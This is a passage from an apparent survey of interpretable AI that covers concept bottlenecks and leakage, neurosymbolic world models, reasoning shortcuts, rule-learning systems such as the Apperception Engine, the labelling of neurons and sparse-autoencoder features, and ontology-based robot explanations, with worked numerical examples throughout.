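The rotated coordinates of the cup and the knife fail the first condition because each depends on both objects. For a pole near the vertical, cos θ meets the first condition but fails the second, because it has the same value at ten degrees to the left and to the right. A representation can therefore be disentangled and still be hard to name. The conditions also don't guarantee a usable scale, since cos(πs), a nonlinear measure of a cart's position on its track, meets both.

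Marconato and colleagues prove that variables meeting these conditions cannot leak. The leaky "upright" fails the first condition because it responds to the direction of the lean as well as its size. On this account, leakage occurs because the variable responds to something outside the concept. Using continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts, which other researchers had blamed, allows leakage but does not cause it.

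A variable can also match its concept in familiar scenes but carry information about something else in new ones. In one experiment, a network learned the shape and size of white figures from pictures in which every figure was in the centre. When each figure was moved towards one of two opposite corners, a classifier could tell which corner from the shape and size values better than chance. The labels for shape and size had not prevented this because position never varied in training.

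The framework extends to groups of variables. A network might represent an object's place on a table by distance and angle where a person uses x and y coordinates, which is acceptable if the person can anticipate how one description changes with the other. Concepts may also affect each other. Heating metal changes its colour, so if someone changes the temperature, the network's colour variable should change too. What a person can anticipate depends on their knowledge and cognitive limits, so Marconato and colleagues leave that part of the definition to user studies.

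They also allow a person's concepts to differ from the causes of the image. Most people can judge whether an apple is red without understanding the biology that makes it ripen. A system therefore succeeds when its concepts match those of the person who will read the explanation, so a doctor and a patient may need different vocabularies for the same scan.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, build on this work with a condition for the whole model. Translating an input into human terms and then predicting with the person's own mental model should give the same result as running the network and translating its output. Checking this for every image is infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.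 Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the model to compress its input into concepts that keep what the task needs, and to use those concepts as the person does. The model and the person share a concept if they apply it to the same objects, just as "black" and "noir" express one concept because they apply to the same objects. Finally, the model must have a form that the person can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

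The 1,024 cases cover only the step from concepts to answer. People would still have to check all 10³⁰ images to confirm that the network assigns the concepts correctly, and they can check only a sample.

### A world model with given rules

A bottleneck model answers one question about one image. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, October 2026) uses named concepts for a complete world model, called a *Concept-Grounded World Model* (CGWM). The model is *neurosymbolic*, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit logical rules.

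They tested it on two grid games. In Ice Slider, an agent slides across an 8-by-8 sheet of ice until it hits a rock or the edge, and it has to stop on a goal. In Two Rooms, an agent has to step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava.

The encoder receives an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept in each cell. The number is the degree of truth of a statement such as "there is a rock in row 3, column 5". Ice Slider has three concepts (agent, rock and goal) and 64 cells, so its state consists of 192 named numbers. The encoder computes the values for each cell from the pixels of that cell alone.

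The predictor has nothing to learn because it applies rules that the researchers wrote in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "next", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Under one rule, an agent that moves right from row 1, column 2 will next be in column 3 if there is no wall there. To make the rules usable in training, the researchers replaced true and false with degrees of truth. In the version that worked best for learning, "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the value ab, and "a or b" has the value a + b − ab.

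Nobody labels the individual images. Each recorded game, or trajectory, comes with yes-or-no labels for the whole game. Ice Slider has one label, whether the agent eventually reached the goal. Two Rooms has three, for reaching the goal, stepping on lava and opening the door. Training adjusts the encoder so that:

1. The degree of truth of each of these statements matches its label.
2. The general constraints hold in every game, such as that there is exactly one agent.
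3. Applying the rules to the concepts in one image gives the concepts that the encoder finds in the next.

An additional term keeps the values from settling at 0 or 1 too early.

One constraint shows how the encoder can learn about walls without wall labels. In a world with only an agent and walls, an agent that tries to move right and stays where it is must have a wall to its right:

always: (agent in column 2 now, and moves right, and agent in column 2 next) → wall in column 3.

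Suppose the encoder gives "agent in column 2" a value of 0.9 in both images and "wall in column 3" a value of 0.2. The condition on the left has the value 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the truth value of the rule is

1 − 0.81 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.35.

The loss is −ln 0.35, or about 1.04. If the encoder raises the wall value to 0.9, as intended, the rule's value becomes 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.08. But if the encoder instead lowers both agent values to 0.1, the rule's value becomes 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01, and an encoder that never detects an agent satisfies the rule perfectly.

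Andreoni and colleagues therefore let this rule change only the wall value, not the agent values. Without this precaution, average F1 over all concepts in the hardest version of Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.) Good rules alone are not enough, since another neurosymbolic model, NeSy-MM, received the same rules and labels but reached only 0.78 on single images.

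For comparison, the researchers adapted LeWorldModel (LeWM), the JEPA trained without labels or reconstruction. They gave it a separate vector for each cell, a reward at every frame and about four times as many training steps. Then they trained a linear probe on the true concepts to read its representation. The following figures are for the two things that change during a game of Two Rooms, the agent's position and the door:

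| Model | Training games | F1, single image | F1, 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LeWM | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| LeWM | 50 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

When LeWM had an image to encode, its representation contained the concepts just as reliably. Its errors came from the learned predictor and grew over the rollout, especially after training on few games. CGWM could hardly drift because, in a world without randomness, exact rules applied to a correct starting state always give the correct next state.

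To plan, CGWM encodes only the first image, imagines the results of many sequences of actions, and adjusts the actions to make "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible. The researchers tried the product rules given above and another version that uses minimum for "and" and maximum for "or", with random noise to help the search. These are the shares of puzzles solved:

| Task | CGWM, minimum and maximum | CGWM, product | LeWM |
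|---|---|---|---|
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 99.8% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, shortest possible length | 100% | 90.4% | 3.6% |
| Two Rooms with a door and no lava | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 84.3% | 7.2% |

In the second row, a single wasted move means failure. LeWM did badly even though it received a new image after every five moves. For the last row, the researchers gave CGWM new rules for the door without changing its encoder, while LeWM had to rely on what it had learned about a door that stays open.

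These comparisons show the value of knowing the rules more than the value of readable concepts, because LeWM had to learn the dynamics from examples and plan with a learned estimate of reward. The two advantages are hard to separate, though, because the researchers could supply the rules only because the concepts were named. A rule about rocks, for example, needs a variable that stands for a rock.

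The method assumes that the rules are complete and correct, that nothing happens at random, and that a single image shows the entire state. In Two Rooms, a closed door can also stop the agent from moving, so the rule about walls makes an exception for doors. If an engineer forgot that exception, training would push the encoder to mark closed doors as walls. The cart-pole doesn't meet the last assumption, since one frame doesn't show velocity. Andreoni and colleagues suggest combining rules with learned parts where knowledge is missing, but warn that weaker rules may let the encoder attach the wrong meanings to its concepts.

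### Right answers with the wrong meanings

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problem of *reasoning shortcuts*. A system learns a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies its rules and gives the right answers in training, but its concepts don't match their names.

Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. It receives labels only for "stop" and "go". Suppose its "red light" output turns on for red lights and for pedestrians, and its "pedestrian" output never turns on. The car still stops whenever it should. If someone asks why it stopped for a child at a green light, it reports a red light.

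The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. An engineer might reuse the concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. The child triggers "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on. Formal verification would not help, because it would prove only that the vehicle always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian". *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats shared meaning between the network and the rules as a condition for any meaningful guarantee.

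In mathematical terms, let c be the true concepts and β(c) the answer that the rules give. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a shortcut by a relabelling α that changes the concepts but never the answer:

β(α(c)) = β(c).

Suppose a network has to read pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the only rule is that each pair adds up to 3. The network could misread every digit d as 3 − d, so that (1, 2) becomes (2, 1), and every pair would still add up to 3. More of these pairs cannot reveal the mistake. A single pair of zeros labelled with its correct sum, 0, would reveal it, because the network would read the zeros as 3s, which add up to 6.

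*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one in the rules. The toy ontology's rule for "falling" has one too, since it still works when the signs of both θ and ω are reversed. But the car's shortcut merges two concepts instead of exchanging them, so it is not strictly a symmetry. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) investigates when symmetries account for the alternative solutions. A general account of when rules determine the meaning of every concept was still an open problem in August 2026.

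Some shortcuts do not require relabelling. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy a constraint trivially, as the encoder does when it detects no agent anywhere. Preventing a rule from influencing its own condition avoids this failure, but it would not stop a car from confusing pedestrians with red lights.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Training on a few pictures of pedestrians at green lights, with both concepts labelled, would penalise the car's shortcut. Engineers can also add rules or train on several tasks at once. If the same concepts had to work for both the ordinary car and the ambulance, the confusion would cause wrong answers in training. Other methods make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, or give it an example of each concept for comparison. Restricting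 the architecture can also rule out many wrong meanings before training starts, as CGWM does with an encoder that reads one cell at a time.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds an ontology to the training objective as a preference about the hidden concepts. For example, if the ontology included the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once, training would favour meanings consistent with that rule.

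When the data fit more than one meaning, a system can at least show its uncertainty. Some methods train several networks to find different solutions, while others favour an even spread of probability over the possible meanings. The car would then report a pedestrian with 50% probability and a red light with 50%, and an engineer would know where labels are needed. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective way to prevent shortcuts without substantial labelling.

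The comparison with the true concepts showed that CGWM avoided shortcuts in its two games. The separate labels for goal and lava probably helped. In a version with one lava cell and a single label for "the game ended early", the encoder could swap goal and lava without breaking a rule, and a planner would then steer the agent into the lava.

### Physical quantities from approximate labels

Grid games have yes-or-no concepts, but a robot's position and speed are continuous. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) train latent variables to represent such quantities without exact labels, because in practice a GPS receiver or radar often gives an interval of possible values. They assume that the true value lies within δ|𝒳|/2 of the interval's centre, where 𝒳 is the quantity's full range and δ is a number between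 0 and 1. On a four-metre track with δ = 0.1, each label places the cart somewhere in a 40-centimetre interval.

Training draws several samples from each estimate and pulls the latent variable towards their average. If the errors are unbiased and vary between frames, they partly cancel out over many frames, so the network can become more accurate than its labels. If a sensor always reads ten centimetres too far to the left, the network would learn the same error.

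The dynamics supply more information. Mao and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the form of the equations of motion but not their constants, such as masses and friction. The model learns these constants along with the encoder. This assumes less than CGWM, which requires the complete rules, but someone must still know which equations apply.

They tried two encoder designs. In the first, a single network computes the physical quantities directly from the image, but it has to preserve visual detail for reconstruction while ignoring that detail to find the physical state. In the second, they train an ordinary image encoder first, then a second encoder that extracts the physical quantities from its output. They also compared continuous latent variables with a fixed set of learned codes.

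In tests on a cart-pole, a simulated lunar lander and Donkey Car (a small self-driving racing car), the two-stage design with discrete codes gave the most accurate and robust physical variables. The models predicted many steps ahead more accurately than purely data-driven ones and recovered the true constants of the systems. This is encouraging for real robots, where approximate readings are far easier to get than exact ones. However, the researchers generated the label errors artificially to fit their assumption, so the results don't show how well the method works with a sensor whose errors don't fit it.

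Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, state the aim as an equation. Let v be a map from the latent variables to the physical state. A world model is physically interpretable if predicting inside the model and then applying v gives the same result as applying v first and then following the true physics:

v(f(z)) = f<sub>phys</sub>(v(z)).

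They recommend using whatever labels are available, from exact values to intervals, and filling the gaps with general assumptions such as smooth motion. One penalty they suggest is the sum of ‖p<sub>t</sub> − 2p<sub>t+1</sub> + p<sub>t+2</sub>‖², where p is position. It is zero for the positions 0, 1, 2 and four for 0, 1, 4. The penalty removes jitter from noisy estimates, but it also favours constant velocity, so it would make a falling pole appear to accelerate less than it does.

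### Readable only where someone planned it

A system designed to be readable is readable only in terms of the concepts its designers chose. CGWM can report where the rocks are, but it has no output for any thin patches in the ice. The designers choose the concepts by guessing which distinctions matter, before the network has learned anything.

The training results can show that the guess was wrong. If the agent sometimes fell through thin ice, CGWM's rules would keep predicting positions that didn't match the next image. The engineer would learn that something was missing, but not what it was.

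There is also some evidence that training on a list of concepts makes closely related quantities outside the list easier to read, though the benefit doesn't seem to extend much further. In the video model of Li, Zhang and colleagues, training on other measured quantities made steering easier to read but did little for the detection of impossible events.

How much this limit matters depends on what people want to know. To keep an agent off lava, an engineer needs a short list of concepts she can write in advance, and it helps that she can state the safety rule directly. A fixed vocabulary is much less useful for finding out whether a network has discovered something people have not thought of, so some researchers let the system invent its own symbols.

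Peper and colleagues suggest a compromise for a self-driving car, with separate branches for the car's own motion, its relation to other vehicles, and a remainder that doesn't need to be interpretable. This avoids forcing everything into the named variables, but the explanation covers only part of what the system uses. Koh and colleagues had rejected such side channels because changing one concept no longer shows that concept's full effect on the answer. An engineer can estimate how much the remainder matters by replacing its values with those from an unrelated scene. If the car then stops braking for cyclists, the named variables did not fully explain why it braked. If nothing changes, she still has to check the named variables for leakage, because one of them may contain hidden information about cyclists.

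## Systems that learn structure first and name it afterwards

A list of concepts written in advance leaves out any distinction its designers did not think of. Some researchers therefore let a system find its own units first and look for human names afterwards. The system may create explicit symbols and write rules with them, or researchers may take an ordinary trained network and use another program to name its parts. Both approaches need a source of names, and the names can be wrong.

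### Inventing objects and predicates

The rule-learning system in *Making Sense of Raw Input (Extended Abstract)* is the *Apperception Engine*, which Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) describe in full in *Making sense of raw input*. It receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a *theory* that reproduces them. A theory consists of objects, predicates (properties and relations), starting facts and rules. *Apperception*, a chapter on the same system, explains the aim by contrasting it with a network that labels pictures "dog". Such a network can pick out dogs, but nothing in it connects "dog" with "mammal" or prevents a dog from also being a cat. An explicit theory makes these connections through rules and constraints.

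The smallest example has two sensors, a and b, each of which is either on or off. Some readings are missing:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory uses three invented predicates, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each sensor cycles through them in that order, and it is on in p₁ and p₂ but off in p₃. Sensor a starts in p₂ and b in p₁. Another theory uses an invented object instead, an unobserved third sensor c. The three sensors form a ring, and at every step each passes its reading to the next. At the start, a and b are on and c is off. Both theories fill the gaps in the same way, with a off at moment 5 and b off at moment 9.

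The engine selects the theory with fewer basic statements in its starting facts and rules. The theory with three predicates has 16 and the one with a hidden sensor, c, has 12, so the engine would select the hidden sensor. No further readings from a and b could confirm that choice, because both theories always make the same predictions for those sensors. The theories can also be translated into each other exactly, because a sensor is in p₂ whenever the sensor before it in the ring is off. The choice of c comes from the way the engine counts statements, so an engineer who wants to know whether c exists has to look for it.

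A theory must also satisfy four *unity conditions*, which Evans and colleagues take from Immanuel Kant's account of how the mind combines sensations into a single experience:

- A chain of relations links any two objects.
- A constraint links every predicate to others or limits how it applies, as "on" excludes "off".
- The facts at each moment satisfy all the constraints, and all the rules about a single moment.
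- General rules govern how one moment leads to the next.

These conditions affect what the engine invents. The theory with three predicates also contains a relation r between a and b, which appears in no rule and predicts nothing. It is there because the conditions require the two objects to be connected, so there is no point in looking for what r stands for in the world.

Evans and colleagues argue that such assumptions are general enough for any situation people can understand, because people always make sense of the world through persistent objects and general laws. This strong claim fits blocks on a table better than smoke, where it is hard to say which objects persist.

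The engine searches for a theory by working through *templates*, which limit the numbers of objects, predicates and rules. A general-purpose logic solver finds the lowest-cost theory that each template allows. The engine must keep searching after it finds a theory, because a larger template sometimes contains one with a lower cost. In the example, allowing a third sensor lowers the cost.

### From pixels to rules

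The first version of the engine needed readings that were already symbols, such as "a is on". The 2021 version can start from pixels. It adds a binary neural network, in which every weight and activation is 0 or 1. Evans and colleagues wrote this network in the same logical language as the rules, so the solver can search for the weights and the rules together.

This creates a danger similar to the collapse of a JEPA. If the network puts every image in the same class, nothing changes and there is nothing to explain. The engine's score, where lower is better, therefore penalises broad classes. Suppose the hidden sequence is ababab, and the engine receives each a as 00 or 01 and each b as 10 or 11. A theory with two alternating classes adds 5 to the score. Each class contains two codes, so specifying which one appeared takes one bit per letter, for a total of 5 + 6 = 11. A theory that puts all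 four codes in one class adds only 1, but specifying the code then takes two bits per letter, for a total of 1 + 12 = 13. The gap grows by one bit with each further letter.

In one test, the engine had to continue number sequences written in ambiguous handwriting. The hardest consisted of groups of three digits, 101, 111, 121, 131 and 141, written one digit per image with nothing to mark where a group ended. A separate network, trained on labelled digits, judged the last image more likely to be a 6 than a 1. The engine explained the sequence by inventing three storage cells that are read in turn, with the middle one increasing by one at each visit. This theory required the last digit to be a 1, which corrected the network's reading, and no similarly simple theory allowed a 6. But people had supplied the meaning of the digits through the labelled images, and had also given the engine the relation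 "is the next number after".

Sokoban, a game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid, was a harder test because the engine had to learn to classify the images itself. Each image had 20 by 20 noisy black-and-white pixels and came with the man's move. The best theory contained four invented predicates. Two of its rules, in words, explain one of them:

1. If the man is directly above a block and moves south, the block is p₃.
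2. If a block is p₃, it will next be one cell lower.

The engine determined what p₃ does, but the phrase "being pushed south" comes from the reader. She can work it out because she already understands the words around p₃, such as "south" and "below". Evans and colleagues also chose the number of objects and the number of object types, and told the engine where the grid cells began and ended, which they call a substantial piece of information.

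The link between pixels and symbols is also unusually easy to check here. The binary network classifies one cell of 5 by 5 pixels at a time, so it has only 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible inputs. A computer could list the network's output for every one, which would be impossible for a network that takes ordinary camera images.

The engine learned from very little data but often failed. Evans and colleagues gave it up to 17 steps from each of ten games and tested it on the rest of each game. Three of the ten theories made no mistakes. One of these is correct for Sokoban maps of any size with any number of blocks, though it describes only the effects of moves, not which moves the game allows. Recurrent networks trained on many more games never became completely accurate.

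Finding a theory for 17 images took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer. Those images have 6,800 pixels in total, fewer than two 64-by-64 frames. The number of possibilities for the solver grows exponentially with the theory's length, so a faster computer alone would not make ordinary video feasible.

In a third test, Evans and colleagues gave the engine less help. They encoded simple patterns such as aabbaabb as short strings of bits, some of them ambiguous, and joined the strings without marking the boundaries. The engine tried different string lengths and numbers of symbols and kept the combination with the best score. For all six sequences, the best-scoring theory correctly predicted the rest of the sequence. With the wrong string length, the engine could put everything in one class and produce a theory in which nothing ever changed.

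The engine's rules also have to be discrete, certain and free of exceptions. To model the cart-pole, the engine would have to divide the pole's angle into ranges such as "leaning slightly" and "leaning far". A pole that leans slightly may fall or swing back, depending on its exact speed, which means many simple rules about these ranges would have exceptions. Evans and colleagues expect the engine to produce only a crude approximation in such cases.

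### Symbols invented during action

Two days of computing is also too long for an agent that has to act. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, February 2026) describes an agent that builds and repairs its theory as it moves. The agent predicts the next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and changes only the rules involved in a mistake. It adds rules that would explain events no rule predicted, and deletes rules that predicted events that did not happen.

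New rules come from templates that users choose. One template is

P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y).

When an explanation needs a predicate that doesn't exist yet, the agent defines one from simpler predicates and keeps it for later use. For example, it can define "is a grandparent of" by applying "is a parent of" twice. The agent also checks whether it already has an equivalent predicate, to avoid duplicates.

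The researchers tested the agent in Lava Crossing, where it has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. The agent died in its first attempt and reached the goal in its second. PPO, a standard neural network method, needed 129 attempts to reach the goal once. The agent's theory settled at 43 rules by step 23, and the same theory worked on a larger grid without further learning.

The researchers interpret several of the invented predicates in English. They read p₂ as "moving" and p₅ as "moving into lava". The agent used p₂ to define both p₅ and p₁, which describes ordinary movement. A person can understand p₅ from its definition, and the agent can use it to avoid death.

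But the agent was given the concept of lava. Its input was a list of facts that included where the lava was, and users had assigned a type to each of the original predicates. It combined known concepts into a new one, much as Harnad's learner builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". This kind of input also makes the comparison with PPO uneven, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they say that a logic-based learner should do better on grids. The theory contained 28 rules that define invented predicates, and the published examples are only a selection, so they show that some of the inventions are readable but not that most are. The agent also keeps every rule that experience has not yet contradicted, so some of its rules may be untested.

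### Explanations as learned programs

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Neural Theorizer*, or NEO, which starts from images and has no vocabulary. It trains on pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after. It learns to represent the change as a short program, a sequence of steps drawn from a fixed number of learned codes. At each step, one part of the network compares the current state with the target and picks a code, and another part, shared by all programs, carries out the step. The codes have no meaning until training gives each one an effect.

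The researchers test an explanation by inferring a program from one pair of images and running it on a different starting image. In GridWorld, an object moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid. NEO was trained on programs of one to three moves, with only a third of the possible combinations. Its programs transferred correctly for 93% of new combinations and 85% of longer sequences of up to eight moves. A network that stored each change as a single code transferred 98% of familiar combinations but none of the new ones.

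A third network stored each change as a continuous vector. It reproduced the original target image 98% of the time, but the same vector worked on another starting image only 0.1% of the time. The vector seems to have contained information about the target image instead of describing the change, which resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. Testing only on the original pairs would not have revealed this.

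Multiplication was harder. NEO had to explain changes such as 73 to 273,750 as a sequence of multiplications by 2, 3, 5 and 7. For programs longer than any in training, it transferred at most 4% correctly. Sampling many candidate programs and selecting the most common answer raised this to between 52% and 71%. NEO had therefore learned useful steps but was poor at choosing the right sequence.

The steps NEO learns depend on how strongly training favours short programs. The researchers choose a number λ, multiply the error after k steps by λᵏ, and keep the program with the lowest result. With λ = 1.2, an extra step is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by more than a sixth. In GridWorld, this made NEO treat combinations of moves, such as "left" and "down", as single units, and transfer to new combinations was only 16%. With λ at 0.8 or 1.0, NEO treated "left" and "down" as separate steps,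 and its programs were about as long as the true ones.

Every intermediate step in NEO also had to produce a valid image, and without this requirement NEO learned nothing useful. The requirement suits an object that moves from cell to cell, since each move produces a valid image, but it may suit other changes less well.

Naming a code is easier than naming a coordinate of an ordinary representation, because a person can run the code and see what it does. If code 5 brightens every photograph she tries, she can call it "brighten" and test it on more photographs. Baek and colleagues could compare their codes with a list of the true operations, including some that never appeared alone in training. They warn that in other settings the codes may not match human concepts or real causes. Their tests were all artificial, with few operations and short programs.

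### Extracting a class hierarchy

Most large networks have no separate symbols to read. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extract a hierarchy of classes from CLIP, the network that matches images with text. They use ten kinds of thing, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks, and proceed as follows:

1. They encode a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat".
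2. They join the closest pair of representations, then repeat this with the resulting groups until a single tree remains. The average of a group stands for the parent class.
3. They name each parent with the help of ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They collect concepts that it links to the members of the group, then choose the one whose representation in CLIP is closest to the average.

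The researchers tested a tree by using it to classify photographs, starting at the top and moving to the closer branch at each level. With the best version of CLIP, 92% of photographs ended in the right class, compared with 95% when the researchers matched each photograph directly against the ten classes. With a smaller version that used single words such as "cat" as its texts, accuracy fell from 70% to 46%, and the tree split photographs by whether they showed a vehicle and then by whether they showed meat.

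These figures show that the tree keeps similar classes together. They are weaker evidence that the parents' names are right, because a photograph would follow the same path if every parent had a meaningless name. The method also always produces a tree and finds a closest name for each parent, even if the network has no such parent class. ConceptNet's links include parts, materials and properties as well as kinds, so the closest name might describe where cats and dogs usually appear instead of what they are.

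Keser and colleagues also compared CLIP with outside ontologies. They added the names of parent classes to each text, for example changing "cat" to "animal, pet, cat", and classified the photographs again. The best model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with parents from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and to 54% with parents suggested by GPT-4, but only to 92% with parents from CLIP's own tree.

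They conclude that CLIP's knowledge conflicts with parts of the outside ontologies or lacks those parts. The errors were concentrated in classes with technical parents such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". But CLIP learned from captions, and few people would write that phrase under a photograph of a frog, so the wording alone might have caused the errors. Repeating the test using everyday names for the same categories would help separate the two explanations.

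The names in this method come from two human sources, ConceptNet and the captions used to train CLIP. A video network such as V-JEPA 2 has no text encoder, so researchers would have to represent each class with labelled pictures. Keser and colleagues did this for the best version of CLIP, using ten pictures per class, and got 80% accuracy.

### Labels for neurons and features

Naming smaller parts of a network creates more chances for error. Pascal Hitzler and colleagues describe single neurons using *concept induction*, a method from formal logic. They divide a set of labelled images into those that activate a neuron strongly and those that don't. A program then searches an ontology for a description that fits the first group and excludes the second. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses a hierarchy of about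 two million classes from Wikipedia as the ontology. Unlike a loose caption, a description from an ontology supports logical inference. If a neuron responds to kitchens and the ontology classes kitchens as rooms, a program can infer that the neuron responds to some rooms.

They tested each description on new images found by searching the web for it, and accepted it if at least 80% of those images activated the neuron. This criterion did not limit how often the neuron could also activate on images that didn't fit the description.

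False alarms can make a neuron's label almost useless. Suppose a neuron labelled "kitchen" responds to 90% of kitchens and 40% of other scenes, and one image in twenty shows a kitchen. Out of 1,000 images, it responds to 45 kitchens and 380 other scenes, so an image that activates it has only about an 11% chance of showing a kitchen. Hitzler and colleagues have since argued that a neuron's label should come with an error margin that includes the neuron's responses to other things.

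A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things because the network stores more features than it has neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It rewrites a representation z as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a much longer list, by minimising

‖z − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|,

where dᵢ is a direction and aᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of the corresponding feature. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. A language model then receives examples that activate a feature strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.

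Researchers score such a description by giving it to another language model, which has to predict where the feature will be active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test for neurons, rather than autoencoder features, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, but only just over 1,000 of the descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues found that even the most confident of these descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concept described.

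Features from sparse autoencoders usually get better descriptions than neurons do. But Heap and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that descriptions of features from language models with random weights scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained ones. The input has structure, and an autoencoder can find some of it in the output of almost any network. A good score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the network learned the concept in training. Testing for that requires a comparison with an untrained network, as it did for alignment maps.

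Most of this work concerns language models, where a short text shows exactly what activated a feature. With video, the language model that writes the label also has to identify what the clips have in common. If a feature of a cart-pole network responds to poles that lean left and are swinging back, the language model might label it only "leaning left". Clips chosen to separate angle from motion would reveal the mistake, but the clips that activate the feature most strongly might not, because they might all look alike.

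### Robots that explain themselves through an ontology

Some roboticists give the robot a formal ontology and generate explanations from the facts it records. *Foundations of ontology-based explainable robots* (Olivares Alarcos, 2024) proposes ontologies as a common framework for explaining a robot's changing beliefs to the people around it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, February 2026) combines this approach with a language model.

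In the test, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. A vision network judged whether each case was damaged. If the network's confidence was below a threshold, the robot left the case for the person. For each run, the system recorded the number of inspections, the total time, and the number of times the robot was unsure, which was called the "cost".

The system then used logical rules to compare runs, calling a run "cheaper" if it had a lower cost, for example. It also classified runs as typical or atypical. For each property, it found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs, and it called a run typical if all three properties were in range. An unusually fast run can therefore be atypical even if nothing went wrong. The researchers chose and defined the word "typical", and the data determined which runs it applied to.

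A program turned the facts about each pair of runs into text, and the language model rewrote that text in simpler words. The researchers compared all 153 pairs from 18 runs. At the most detailed level, the rewriting cut the average text from 1,789 words to 132 and raised its score on a standard readability formula from 48 to 85 (higher scores mean easier reading). One rewritten explanation was 941 words long and scored −147, worse than the original.

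To check that the meaning had survived, the researchers measured how similar the words of the two texts were. The average at this level was 0.79 out of 1. The measure ignores word order, so "run A is cheaper than run B" and "run B is cheaper than run A" would score 1, and an explanation that reverses the facts can still score high. Since the facts are available in logical form, a program could check each rewritten claim against them. The researchers did not test the explanations with users.

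Even a perfect rewrite would describe only the symbolic layer. It could include the fact that the robot was unsure three times, but not whether the cause was a scratch, a reflection or a fault in the network. If a person asked about the cause, the language model might make one up, because the recorded facts don't include it.

The comparisons can also mislead people about how accurate the robot's perception is. To get varied runs, the researchers changed the confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, fewer cases need a second inspection, so the run becomes cheaper and usually faster. The system could then rate that run as better even if the robot had passed two damaged cases without a second inspection. Every recorded fact would be correct, but the list of properties does not include the number of damaged cases missed.

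Adding that number to the ontology would be simple if someone checked the cases afterwards, but explaining why the network missed them would be much harder. The ontology would need a term for the cause, such as "reflection", and the engineer would need evidence that reflections changed the network's output. She could get it by photographing the same case with and without a reflection and comparing the results. Logical rules can use such a finding, but they cannot derive it from a record of how often the robot's confidence was low.

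## Comparisons with human concepts and studies with users

A word such as "reflection" explains a robot's mistake only if the reader would apply it to the same cases as the system does. Rules and probes cannot show whether the reader would, because that depends on how people use their concepts. Researchers have to ask people, or compare people's judgements with a network's outputs.

### Learning words from one child's video

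In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head and transcripts of what people nearby said. The video came from SAYCam, a collection of recordings of three children aged 6 to 32 months.

An image encoder first learned from the child's video without words. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a linear layer on its output, along with a small network that turned utterances into vectors. This second stage moved each frame's vector towards the vector of the words spoken at that moment and away from those of other utterances. A word could therefore be linked only to distinctions that a linear map could extract from the frozen encoder. This is much like naming the variables of a network that learned without labels, except that the names came from the parents' everyday speech.

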